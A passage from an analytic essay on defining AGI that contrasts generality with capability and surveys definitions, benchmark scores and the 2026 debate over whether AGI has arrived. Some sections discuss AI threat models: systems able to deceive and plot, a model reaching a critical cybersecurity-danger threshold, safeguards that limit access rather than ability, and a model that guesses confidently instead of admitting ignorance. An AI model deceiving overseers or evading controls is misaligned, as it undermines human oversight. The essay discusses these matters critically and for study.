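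Treating generality as a matter of degree resolves much of the dispute. LeCun can agree that humans are more general than octopuses, and Hassabis can agree that humans fall far short of Solomonoff induction. But the predictors in the coin example are unusually easy to rank, because each can do roughly everything the previous one can and more. A bat and a blind person with a stick can each do things the other can't, so to rank them we would have to decide how much each task counts, as Legg and Hutter did with their weights. Someone who gives a lot of weight to tasks humans can't do will rank humans lower.

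LeCun's complaint about the word "general" also holds if generality comes in degrees. "General" is a poor synonym for "human-level", because the human level is a position on both the generality and capability scales. But this is a reason to keep the two terms separate, as the early definitions of AGI did by not mentioning humans.

### Protein and laundry

Part of the disagreement is about engineering. Goldfeder and colleagues want separate AIs for predicting protein structures and folding laundry. They expect specialists to outperform generalists because resources are limited. In biology, an organism that suits many environments is rarely the best suited to any of them. In machine learning, training a model on several unrelated tasks can make it worse at each, an effect called *negative transfer*. Their strongest example is AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress on protein structure by specializing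 in it.

Goldblum and colleagues describe a trend in the other direction, from separate hand-designed methods for images, text and tables to a single kind of network that handles all of them. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on many tasks can help when the tasks share structure, but they cite models that send each query to a specialised part of the network as evidence that specialisation is necessary. Yet someone who gives such a model a poem and then a spreadsheet is using one system for both. Its specialised parts explain how it can handle such different tasks, much as the separate areas of a brain do for a person.

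LeCun is less categorical in a conversation with James Manyika, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), where he says the protein models that work are specialised but hopes for more generic ones later. A blog post from March 2026, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence: Immediate Thoughts*, accepts that humans are specialised but rejects the conclusion, recommending that researchers reduce negative transfer instead of giving up on general AI. It also raises the question of whether a general system would have thought of tackling protein folding. People chose this problem for AlphaFold, and picking a promising problem out of all of science takes some breadth.

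### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (SAI). They define it as AI "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" that can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human domain. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They favour building it with world models and with learning from unlabelled data, but the definition doesn't require either.

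The definition of SAI drops the word "general" but keeps both scales. "Any task humans can do", plus useful tasks they can't, sets a range, and "exceed humans" sets a level. SAI has to be able to learn the tasks but needn't do them from the start, so it requires generality in the learning sense, and more of it than humans have. An AI that met the definition would satisfy nearly everyone who uses "AGI" for a system that can learn to do whatever people do.

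The paper sorts existing definitions along two axes other than generality and capability. The first, which the paper confusingly calls "capability", separates systems that can learn tasks from systems that can already do them. The second is the scope of the tasks: anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. Neither axis measures how well a system must perform, so a machine that could learn every human job to the standard of a clumsy apprentice would be in the same place as one that could learn them all to the standard of a master.

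Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition to be feasible, consistent and assessable, and reject the main rival definitions for failing at least one of these criteria. Some of these rejections are hasty. They call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because no finite system could do well in every computable environment, but the definition is a scale, which can be useful even if nothing reaches the top. They also list OpenAI's charter definition twice, once attributing it to Morris and colleagues, who had only quoted it, and reject it for a different reason each time.

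SAI has trouble with the same requirements. Its scope is unsettled because the paper's abstract requires only superhuman learning of anything *important* that humans can do, while the formal definition covers any task. Goldfeder and colleagues leave "utility" undefined and say that economic value or social agreement might serve. They also reject a single model for everything and recommend combining specialists where necessary. As with the charter, this makes it unclear whether one system has to meet the definition or a collection can.

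The proposed measure has a more serious fault, because speed of learning doesn't measure the range of things a system can learn. AlphaZero needed less than two hours to overtake the champion shogi program, and few people have learned anything so well so fast. By speed alone it would look like a great advance towards SAI, though it can learn only board games. To detect this limit, examiners would have to test a system on many unrelated tasks, which requires the list of domains that Goldfeder and colleagues hoped to do without. Speed also depends on hardware. Twice as many chips might halve the time a system needs to learn a game without changing the learning method. In their closing discussion, Goldfeder and colleagues refer to efficiency under realistic limits on resources, which is a better measure and close to the one Chollet proposed in 2019. They say that his definition is the most similar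 to theirs, except that he calls the result general.

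## Can generality and capability vary independently?

Two properties can differ in meaning and still be correlated, as height and weight are. AlphaZero shows that a system can be capable without being general, since it is superhuman at a few board games and can do nothing else. In most of the 2021 experiments by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, generality and capability were largely unrelated. But those experiments used small, self-contained tasks such as mazes and letter series, and there are reasons to expect a closer link in machines that do research or run a business.

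### Blue cars and red cars

Suppose a company wants an AI that can drive blue cars but not red ones. Training it only on blue cars wouldn't prevent it from driving red ones, because steering, braking and watching for pedestrians don't depend on the car's color. To drive any blue car reliably, the AI would also have to cope with roads and accidents that nobody had foreseen, and these are the same for red cars. The company would have to add something to stop the AI from driving red cars, and if that failed, the AI could drive them as well as it drives blue ones.

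In debates about AI safety, some people suggest that developers should build an AI that knows how to do good things but not bad ones. Ruthenis (2023) argues in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* that nobody can build an AI that is able to engineer nanotechnology but unable to deceive and plot, because both draw on the same underlying ability. If many tasks share hidden subproblems in this way, a system that gets better at one will get better at others, so it will become more general as it becomes more capable.

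Not all tasks are related like this. A program can clearly play noughts and crosses without a mind general enough to do everything people do. Superhuman Go also turned out to be possible with a specialised method, although some people had predicted that it would require general AI. Most pairs of tasks lie somewhere between the two cars and the two games. Where a pair lies depends on how much we would need to change a system that does one task before it could do the other.

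We may underestimate the overlap, as the ancient Greek in the earlier example underestimated the overlap between sailing and forging. If we can predict that future discoveries about the brain will reveal more overlap, we should already believe that there is more than we can see now.

AI systems have often become capable at particular tasks without becoming general. A reader of Ruthenis's essay pointed out that people once thought logic, planning, strategy games, language and art all required a core of generality, and that engineers then found ways to do them without one. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* similarly lists chess, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and driving as tasks that machines learned while still able to do little else. But large language models have weakened the argument that such tasks don't require generality, because a single model can now write, plan, program and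 prove theorems.

### Is generality all or nothing?

Ruthenis makes the stronger claim that a system is either general or not, with nothing in between. He compares generality to *Turing-completeness*, the property that lets a computer run any program if it has enough memory. A machine that falls just short of Turing-completeness can't run some programs, however large it is.

In a discussion below the essay, Ruthenis says that a generally capable mind needs both a way to build a description of any new environment and an algorithm that can use any such description to solve problems. A system that met only the first requirement could form an accurate picture of an unfamiliar factory but could not work out how to make anything there. According to Ruthenis, humans meet both requirements. They can treat a long series of chess moves as a strategy, or a mass of traders as a market, and then reason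 about the strategy or the market by its own rules.

Below the threshold, a system has only a fixed stock of methods. Ruthenis thought in 2023 that language models were still below it. If we tell a model that a made-up word equals −1 and ask it to add 3, it answers 2. The model may do this just by putting the word into a ready-made slot for a variable's name, rather than by learning. Ruthenis suggests that models have an enormous hierarchy of such slots, covering nearly every idea people have had, and can't create new kinds of slot.

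This theory still treats generality and capability as separate scales. A system that had only just become general could be weak, because the general part of its mind might have little computing power or rarely overrule the older parts. Humans lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years after their brains reached modern size. But Ruthenis doubts that a weak general AI would stay weak for long. Developers already train their models on a huge scale, so the first general one might go from barely general to far more capable than humans within a few steps of a single training run.

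One reader objected to the threshold, replying that Turing-completeness is an extremely low bar, which even a computer with a single type of instruction can meet. If generality is similar, simple neural networks may have crossed the threshold by about 1995, and there is no jump still to come.

Another critic accepts that universality is all or nothing but expects the abilities behind it to grow smoothly. A child either can or can't reach a light switch, but doesn't need a growth spurt to reach it for the first time. Similarly, an AI's methods could gradually broaden until they were sufficient for any new field. The critic thinks it plausible that language models have already passed that point.

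Ruthenis answers that a universal system could build new ideas on its own earlier ones, without waiting for experiments or more training, and would therefore speed up. The critic agrees but points out that AI already helps researchers build better AI, and sees no reason why the new feedback loop should be much stronger than this one. Ruthenis then cites programs that predict protein shapes better than any method people had devised by hand, to suggest that existing data contain many discoveries a fast thinker could make without new experiments. That may be true, but those programs are narrow, so they are poor evidence that generality is what makes such discoveries possible. The critic's argument is stronger, because a threshold doesn't imply a jump unless something else makes progress much faster beyond it.

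Some of the essay's evidence is also out of date. In 2023, Ruthenis found language models' ideas "stale" and saw no scientific breakthroughs from them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, describes how Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best figure of 240. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports two solved problems in black hole physics.

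Ruthenis had already argued that a model may not need new concepts to produce such results. It has read nearly everything, so it can combine a fact from physics with one from biology even if no single person knows both. Requiring discoveries that can't be made this way would be unfair, since most humans would fail too. As a better test, Ruthenis proposed removing a whole field, such as computational complexity theory, from the training data. Researchers could then give the AI the problems that led people to create that field and see whether it reinvents the field.

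Without such a test, the theory is hard to refute, but its claim that there is "nothing in-between" looks doubtful. Ruthenis expected an AI without general intelligence to be useless for original research and an AI with it to be a threat to human existence. Current models do original research but fail at a lot of routine work. Either they can do this research without being general, or they became general without the predicted leap. Ruthenis could still call them weak general AIs and expect the leap later.

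### Goals that cross domains

Many hard goals require breadth for the simpler reason that they depend on several domains at once. A reader of *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* gives the example of planning an expedition like Columbus's. The organiser has to decide how much time to spend persuading royalty to fund the voyage, inspecting the ships and testing the crew. Separate programs could advise on each task, but something has to weigh a bigger budget against a sounder hull.

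Weakness in one domain can also make a whole project fail. If an expedition has ten independent stages and the organiser has a 90% chance of succeeding at each, the chance of completing all ten is about 35%. If the organiser is certain to succeed at nine stages but has a 10% chance at the tenth, the chance of completing all ten is 10%.

This link doesn't extend to every hard task. A mathematician can prove a theorem without understanding ships or kings. A task can be difficult because it demands great depth in one domain or some competence in many. If we reserve the top of the difficulty scale for tasks of the second kind, the most capable systems will be general by definition. If we put unsolved theorems there instead, a narrow theorem-prover could be among the most capable systems.

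### When breadth costs depth

Developers have limited money, computing power and time, so they may have to give up some depth to gain breadth. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* illustrates this with three imaginary abilities (social, spatial and scientific), each scored from 0 to 100. An AI's power is the product of its scores, so an AI that scores zero on any ability has no power. In this example, the three AIs below are equally hard to build. The averages are added here for comparison.

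| Social, spatial and scientific scores | Power (product) | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 | 15 | 5 |
| 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 | 36.7 | 5 |

The specialist has the most power, even though multiplying the scores penalises weaknesses. This result depends entirely on the assumption about effort. If every point took the same effort, the effort that produced 10, 10, 10 could instead produce 20, 5, 5, whose power is only 500, compared with the generalist's 1,000. In this model, specialising gives more power only if neglecting the other abilities makes one ability much easier to improve. The post suggests this could happen if, for example, adding spatial ability upset the delicate balance of a mind built for social skill.

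Developers might avoid the trade-off by connecting specialists. If an AI with scores of 100, 5, 5 and another with 5, 100, 5 worked together perfectly, the pair would have scores of 100, 100, 5 and a power of 50,000. In the post's example, however, they fit together badly and reach only 21, 21, 5, which gives them a power of 2,205, less than the 2,500 each has alone.

Human history seems to favour generalists. As one reader objected, people became chemical engineers and programmers before evolution produced any species specialised in those jobs. The post's author replied that a minimum of understanding and planning may achieve a lot, and that this doesn't tell us whether more would achieve much beyond that.

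Recent AI models show little sign of a trade-off. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all of the several dozen ability tests for which OpenAI gives both models' scores. Astra gained 42 percentage points on a test of scientific research workflows but less than half a point on one of life-science tasks. OpenAI chose which tests to publish, however. The argument for a trade-off also assumes fixed resources, and a new model may have a different budget, data or methods, so these results don't refute it.

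Results for a later pair of models are more mixed. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) finds that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 2 points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on a broad index but 3 points lower on a programming index, mainly because it left out key facts more often when answering questions about code. The loss could have resulted from improving other abilities, or it could just be an accident of training.

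### Is capability a single scale?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the assumption, made in the arguments so far, that capability is one quantity that can rise or fall. Their definition of intelligence is close to Legg and Hutter's, but they think that any single score would be arbitrary. To produce one, someone would have to list the kinds of task, decide how much each counts and combine the results. One way of doing this might score an AI's intelligence at 3.56, while another, about equally plausible, might produce a very different number. More careful measurement wouldn't help, because there is no fact about which weights are right.

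They call an intelligence *familiar* to the extent that it thinks as people do and *strange* to the extent that it doesn't. Their main example is image recognition, where researchers can make a program mislabel a photograph by altering it in ways that no person would notice. Experiments by other researchers showed that these programs respond consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. This counts against critics who have taken such mistakes as proof that the program understands nothing. People also make consistent mistakes when they look at optical illusions.

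Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that one ridiculous error, such as mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle, doesn't show that an AI lacks general intelligence. By the same reasoning, an AI's excellent result on an IQ test doesn't show that it has broad abilities.

The leading models of late 2026 seem to fit this description. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that the writer Ethan Mollick called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", meaning its abilities are uneven. OpenAI's scores for GPT-6 Astra are uneven too.

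| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turning known software flaws into working attacks | 78.5% | 100% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| SRE-Bench | Working out what a program does without its source code | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Scientific research workflows | 22.4% | 64.6% |
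| Agents' Last Exam | Professional work with many steps | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Office workflows | 18.1% | 41.4% |

吴 reads such results as showing that Astra does very well when the rules are clear and a computer can check the answer, but often fails when a task is long and its goal is vague. The November update, GPT-6.2 Astra, raised the score on Agents' Last Exam by another 5.2 points, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). That score is still far below the mathematics score.

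But these percentages come from different tests, so the gaps between them are hard to interpret. Astra's scores for mathematics and office workflows differ by 56 points, but its scores on two versions of ExploitBench, which test the same kind of task, differ by 61. It scored 100% on the original and 39% on a version that OpenAI built from flaws found between June and August 2026, partly out of concern that the older flaws had appeared in models' training data. A low score on AutomationBench could therefore mean that the tasks are very hard rather than that Astra is unusually bad at office work.

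We would need human scores on the same tests to establish that Astra's profile is strange, and OpenAI gives none for the tests in the table. We can still reasonably guess that the profile is unlike any person's, because very few office workers could solve a research mathematics problem, but most can complete their own workflows.

Artificial Analysis provides an example that doesn't depend on comparing unrelated tests. GPT-6.2 Astra answers more factual questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2, but when it doesn't know the answer, it guesses 59% of the time instead of admitting it. Knowing many facts and recognising which ones you don't know are different abilities, and a single knowledge score would hide the gap between them.

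The problem of weights is also real. Artificial Analysis combines many tests into an Intelligence Index. GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 on one version of the index and about 57 on the next, although the model hadn't changed. Different weights can also reverse a ranking, as two of the tests in OpenAI's announcement show:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6 | 87.8 |
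| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2 | 65.0 |
| Average, if both count equally | 77.4 | 76.4 |
| Average, if Humanity's Last Exam counts twice | 70.7 | 72.6 |

Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on every test of ability with a score for both, so it ranks higher however those tests are weighted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. Capability is therefore a partial ranking, in which some pairs of systems have a definite order and others don't. We can often say that one system is more capable than another, but no single point is well described as "the human level".

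Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and recommend abandoning the categories of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence, because every intelligence is narrow in some ways and general in others. Their argument doesn't require this, since a property can come in degrees and have several dimensions and still be worth naming, as health is. They also expect people to keep outperforming machines at some things as long as the two are built differently. They may be right, but machines' current weaknesses are a poor guide to where people will stay ahead, since the score on AutomationBench more than doubled from one model to the next.

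### Keeping an AI narrow

If generality and capability can vary separately, developers might make an AI safe by limiting only one of them. They could let it become extremely capable, but only in harmless domains. The car example suggests this will be difficult wherever harmless and harmful tasks require the same work.

In computer security, an AI that finds a flaw so that someone can repair it has also done much of an attacker's work. OpenAI lets the public use Astra to review and patch code, but the model refuses more advanced requests, such as writing a program that demonstrates an attack. The company admits that its safety checks sometimes interrupt legitimate defensive work. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to anyone and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while approved organisations can apply for access to Claude Mythos 5.2.

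These safeguards narrow what users can get from a model without narrowing what it can do. In the example, the AI can still drive red cars, but the company keeps users from having it do so.

Removing the ability itself would be more thorough. Ruthenis expects this to work only on systems with a fixed set of methods, since a truly general AI could rediscover the missing ones. Even if that is wrong, removing everything that could help an attacker would also remove much of what defenders need.

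A chess program is narrow, but it is harmless because of its domain. A program that could only design viruses would be just as narrow and far more dangerous. Several readers of *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* made this point, and one added that a person who uses such a program supplies the generality it lacks. The post's model multiplies scores to get power, so an AI with scores of 100, 0, 0 has no power by itself. If it worked smoothly with a person whose scores were 10, 10, 10, the pair would have scores of 100, 10, 10 and a power of 10,000, ten times the person's own.

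### Keeping an AI weak

An AI could do many kinds of things but nothing very difficult. It might book trains, sort letters and answer simple questions about any subject. People could understand its plans and stop the bad ones.

A system can be weak on average but strong in a dangerous domain. GPT-6 Astra fails more than half of the office workflows on AutomationBench, yet OpenAI finds that it meets the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity danger. In expert tests without the usual safeguards, it could use previously unknown flaws to run its own code in browsers specially protected against attack. A limit on capability would therefore have to apply separately to each dangerous domain.

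A weak general AI might also be hard to recognise. Ruthenis argues that it would behave almost exactly like a non-general system, so its developers could keep training it without noticing the important change. Even if they studied it, they might learn mostly about its older, specialised parts. The critic who expects smooth growth suggests increasing an AI's resources very slowly, so that people would encounter a slightly superhuman system before a vastly superhuman one. Ruthenis replies that even a slightly superhuman AI would be too dangerous to experiment on.

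Speed can make up for some lack of capability. One reader of *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* argued that human minds copied onto computers and running a thousand times faster would threaten humanity, though they would be no more general than we are. Another replied that he wasn't worried about chicken minds running at the same speed. Running faster helps only with problems that a mind could eventually solve, and chickens may be able to solve few problems that would make them dangerous.

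An AI acting alone needs some breadth to be dangerous, though perhaps much less than a person has. People might block the only approach a narrow AI can try, whereas a general one can look for another. The post concludes that the most dangerous AI might have "a bare minimum amount of general intelligence" and an overwhelming advantage in one area, like the system with scores of 100, 5, 5. A reader compared this system to a dictator who is brilliant at taking power but has no sensible idea what to do with it.

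Chilson and Schwitzgebel repeat the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that people who expect AI to become humanlike before it becomes superintelligent may be caught off guard. An AI could be very bad at folding laundry or keeping a calendar and still be able to break into a hospital's computers.

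## Disputes over whether AGI has arrived

Current AI models are so uneven that the same model can meet one definition of AGI and fail another. The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 started a public argument over whether AGI had arrived, and some of the most prominent people in it never defined the term.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Greg Brockman spoke those words at the end of a press briefing on September 3, the day OpenAI released Astra. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) also quotes him suggesting that people may one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. He was more direct in an interview, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." But according to Huxiu, when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the word was no longer tied to the company's agreement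 with Microsoft and was now more of a spiritual concept.

TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Brockman was relying on an OpenAI phrase, "systems generally smarter than humans". If so, the phrase leaves the dispute largely unresolved, because it could mean smarter at nearly everything, which would exclude a model that fails at most office workflows, or smarter on balance, which might include it.

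Brockman thought Astra's ability to operate a computer was particularly important, because Astra can fill out forms and work through spreadsheets, often at superhuman speed. So much work happens on computers that this is some evidence of generality, but it is weak evidence of capability because most forms are easy. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does things he could do on his own, but faster.

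Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He gave no definition either. He had already declared AGI once that year, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived* (2026). Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, and Huang used the post to advertise the number of Nvidia chips behind the model. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, found that the stock market barely reacted. Huang's financial interest doesn't make his claim false, but nobody can check it without a definition.

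The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, answered that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus pointed to ten varied tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had chosen for a bet. They had agreed that success at eight of them would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like tests for superintelligence. If so, Marcus was asking for more capability while describing the tasks as evidence of generality. Forrester's headline separates generality from capability by accepting that AGI has arrived but rating it as weak.

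Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was sure Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Such failures would count against Astra's generality, at least by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' measure, which penalises failures on tasks far below the limit of what a system can do. They wouldn't show that Astra can't solve very hard problems.

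TNW contrasts Huang's post with an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the same day. Pachocki called for extreme caution, arguing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The two statements are compatible, because Huang claimed that a certain kind of system exists, while Pachocki wrote about whether developers can control such systems.

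Huxiu argues that Astra can't be AGI because people would have stopped arguing about whether AGI has arrived if AI had really crossed the threshold. That doesn't follow, because people who agree about everything a cat can do still argue about whether it is a general intelligence.

### Comparing Astra with published tests

A week after the release, the AGI Society compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence over the decades, none of which it considered generally accepted. They include Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test, in which a system must create something its designers can't explain from its design. For these two, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Its list also includes Nilsson's employment test and the coffee test, which requires a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

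The society concluded that Astra's published scores are evidence about several proposed dimensions of general intelligence, but that nobody had directly tested it on others. Astra may have the untested abilities, so the comparison leaves its generality uncertain and doesn't show that it is low.

The report also warns against adding up the abilities of different systems. Within days of Brockman's remarks, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and check it. The result shows how capable OpenAI's best system is, but it adds less to the case for Astra, because one model's ability to prove theorems and another's ability to fill out forms don't make either model general.

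Capability also depends on how reliable a system has to be. Huxiu reports that Astra can work independently on tasks for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. Someone who needs consistently reliable work could therefore rate the model much lower than someone who wants only an occasional brilliant result.

### Two scores for the same model

OpenAI's launch posts cited a test called ARC-AGI-3, in which a player explores unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, first gave the games to about 500 members of the public. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how few actions the player needs.

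ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two very different sets of results for Astra, from two *harnesses*. A harness is the software around a model that determines what information the model receives and retains.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
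| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard harness, Astra can carry only its written notes from one request to the next. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work.

The people who set the human baseline remembered what they had been thinking, so in this respect the adapter is closer than the standard harness to the conditions of the human test. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it gives every company's model the same interface, and because the foundation believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it.

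TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many outlets, including TNW itself, had misleadingly compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%. That is still an enormous gain, and earlier in the year ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had reported scores of just 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

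Other models have since caught up. In November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list doesn't label the harness, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the adapter run, so the others probably used adapters too. On the standard harness, Mowshowitz reports 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 79% for Fable 5.2, reversing the order of the two models. Choosing a harness therefore means deciding whether "the system" is the model alone or the model with its memory software.

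ARC Prize refused to call Astra AGI based on either score. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels and about half as many on average, so ARC Prize accepts that it is more efficient than people at these games. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world. ARC Prize therefore objects on grounds of generality, because Astra has shown excellent learning on only one kind of task.

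The foundation's efficiency comparison also leaves out everything the player learned beforehand, because it counts only the actions taken in the game. Chollet's 2019 formula would count that earlier learning as well. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, made the same complaint about today's models in general to Musser, saying that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to train on the whole internet first.

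### The end of the Microsoft clause

Brockman's answer about Microsoft referred to a contract in which the arrival of AGI once had legal consequences. Under the October 2025 version, Microsoft would have kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until a panel of experts verified AGI, whichever came first. According to Willison, the companies said in February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it remained in force.

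Two months later, Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms that don't mention AGI. According to Microsoft (2026), its licence to OpenAI's models still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so an executive's announcement of AGI would no longer change what either company owes the other.

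While the clause lasted, the two companies had opposite financial interests in whether AGI had arrived. The new terms remove that source of bias, but they also remove a procedure that would have required someone to apply a written definition of AGI to an actual system.

### Broad and shallow, or broad and deep?

In their 2023 Noema essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made a modest claim about the capability of the language models of the time. They compared the models with ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but people could program it for many purposes, unlike its predecessors. They argued that the models likewise had many flaws but had already achieved "the key property of generality".

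In *AGI versus broad shallow intelligence*, Marcus accepts much of this. He calls language models "undeniably wide (if not fully general)" and says they can attempt many kinds of problem, but he considers their answers superficial and rarely trustworthy. His disagreement with the essay is mainly about whether something broad but weak should be called AGI.

A commentary in *Nature* in February 2026 made a claim that Marcus can't accept so easily. Its authors, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, work in philosophy, linguistics and computer science. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that they require both *breadth*, meaning abilities in several domains, and *depth*, meaning strong performance within them. They argue roughly as follows:

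1. A common informal definition of general intelligence is the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do.
2. No individual is perfect or has mastered every subject, so it would be unfair to demand either of a machine. A machine also needn't think like a person or be superintelligent.
3. We judge other people's intelligence from what they do and say, without looking inside their heads, and should judge machines the same way.
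4. The evidence comes in three tiers. The first is ordinary conversation, the second is expert work such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems in several fields, and the third is revolutionary discovery.
5. Language models have reached the first two tiers, and we call individual people generally intelligent on much weaker evidence.

For the first tier, Johnson cites an experiment in which judges thought GPT-4.5 was human 73% of the time, more often than they thought actual humans were.

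The fifth step is the weak point. We can credit a person with general intelligence after a short conversation because we know which abilities people tend to have together. Someone who wins a mathematics medal can almost certainly also count the chairs in a room and remember what happened yesterday. A machine may have one of these abilities without the others, so the same evidence doesn't justify the same conclusion about a machine unless we already know that its abilities are linked as a person's are.

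The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a related objection in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. He argues that a big enough lookup table could give all the right answers through a keyboard, but only the people who filled it in would be intelligent. He doesn't consider it a bias to treat humans and machines differently, because how a system came to produce its answers is relevant evidence. Measuring a machine's generality and capability couldn't settle whether it has any intelligence in Maudlin's sense, because his table could score arbitrarily high on both.

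Other replies to the commentary concern autonomy and physical skills. The commentary compares language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which could answer questions accurately without setting its own goals. Will Conner replies that general intelligence plausibly requires a system to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them. That requirement would be a third condition, in addition to generality and capability. The commentary also argues that intelligence doesn't depend on physical skills, citing Stephen Hawking, whose disability didn't diminish his intelligence. Daniel Story replies that controlling a body is one of the things human minds do, so a definition based on human cognitive tasks should include it. This second dispute is about generality, because it concerns which tasks a system must be able to do.

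The commentary also dismisses the objection that language models need far more data than children. It argues that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given standard is as good as one who took a year. That is correct about capability, but someone who uses "general" to mean able to learn new things efficiently, as Chollet does, would still want to know which of the two would learn a new game such as shogi faster.

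Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Nature* and published a longer version online. *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* argues that high scores on known tests don't establish flexibility in new situations, which is what the founders of the field meant by AGI. It describes an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was mixed or thin, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to answer confidently.

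They are right that the early definitions emphasised adapting to new problems. The definition in the 2007 book also mentioned autonomous self-control, which supports their complaint that current models lack lasting goals. But their figures on how few workplace tasks AI could perform are evidence against AGI having arrived in a later, economic sense, because the early definitions didn't require a machine to do human jobs. Part of their argument about capability has also become less convincing. They played down AI's mathematical results as rapid recombination of known techniques applied to sometimes obscure problems, but the Navier–Stokes problem is well known.

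Two other critics reject the question of whether AGI has arrived. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects that the commentary slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that makes people think of science-fiction robots and superintelligence. The post describes human-level intelligence as "a complicated grab bag of abilities", so it answers both yes and no to whether AI has it. Vannacci, in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, argues that human minds and language models can't be compared directly. If so, "human-level" has no clear meaning for a machine, though we could still measure how many kinds of task the machine can do.

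### Should the definition include most people?

Under the commentary's standard, AGI needs to do no more than an individual human can. In July 2025, a writer on an AI forum had complained that many definitions of AGI require much more. "Anything a human can do" includes what Einstein did, so a machine meeting that standard would have to match the best person in every field at once, which no person has ever come close to doing. The writer thought a definition of general intelligence should include at least the average human, and proposed five terms.

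| Term | Range of abilities | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Baby AGI | Solving new problems | Within the human range, possibly below average |
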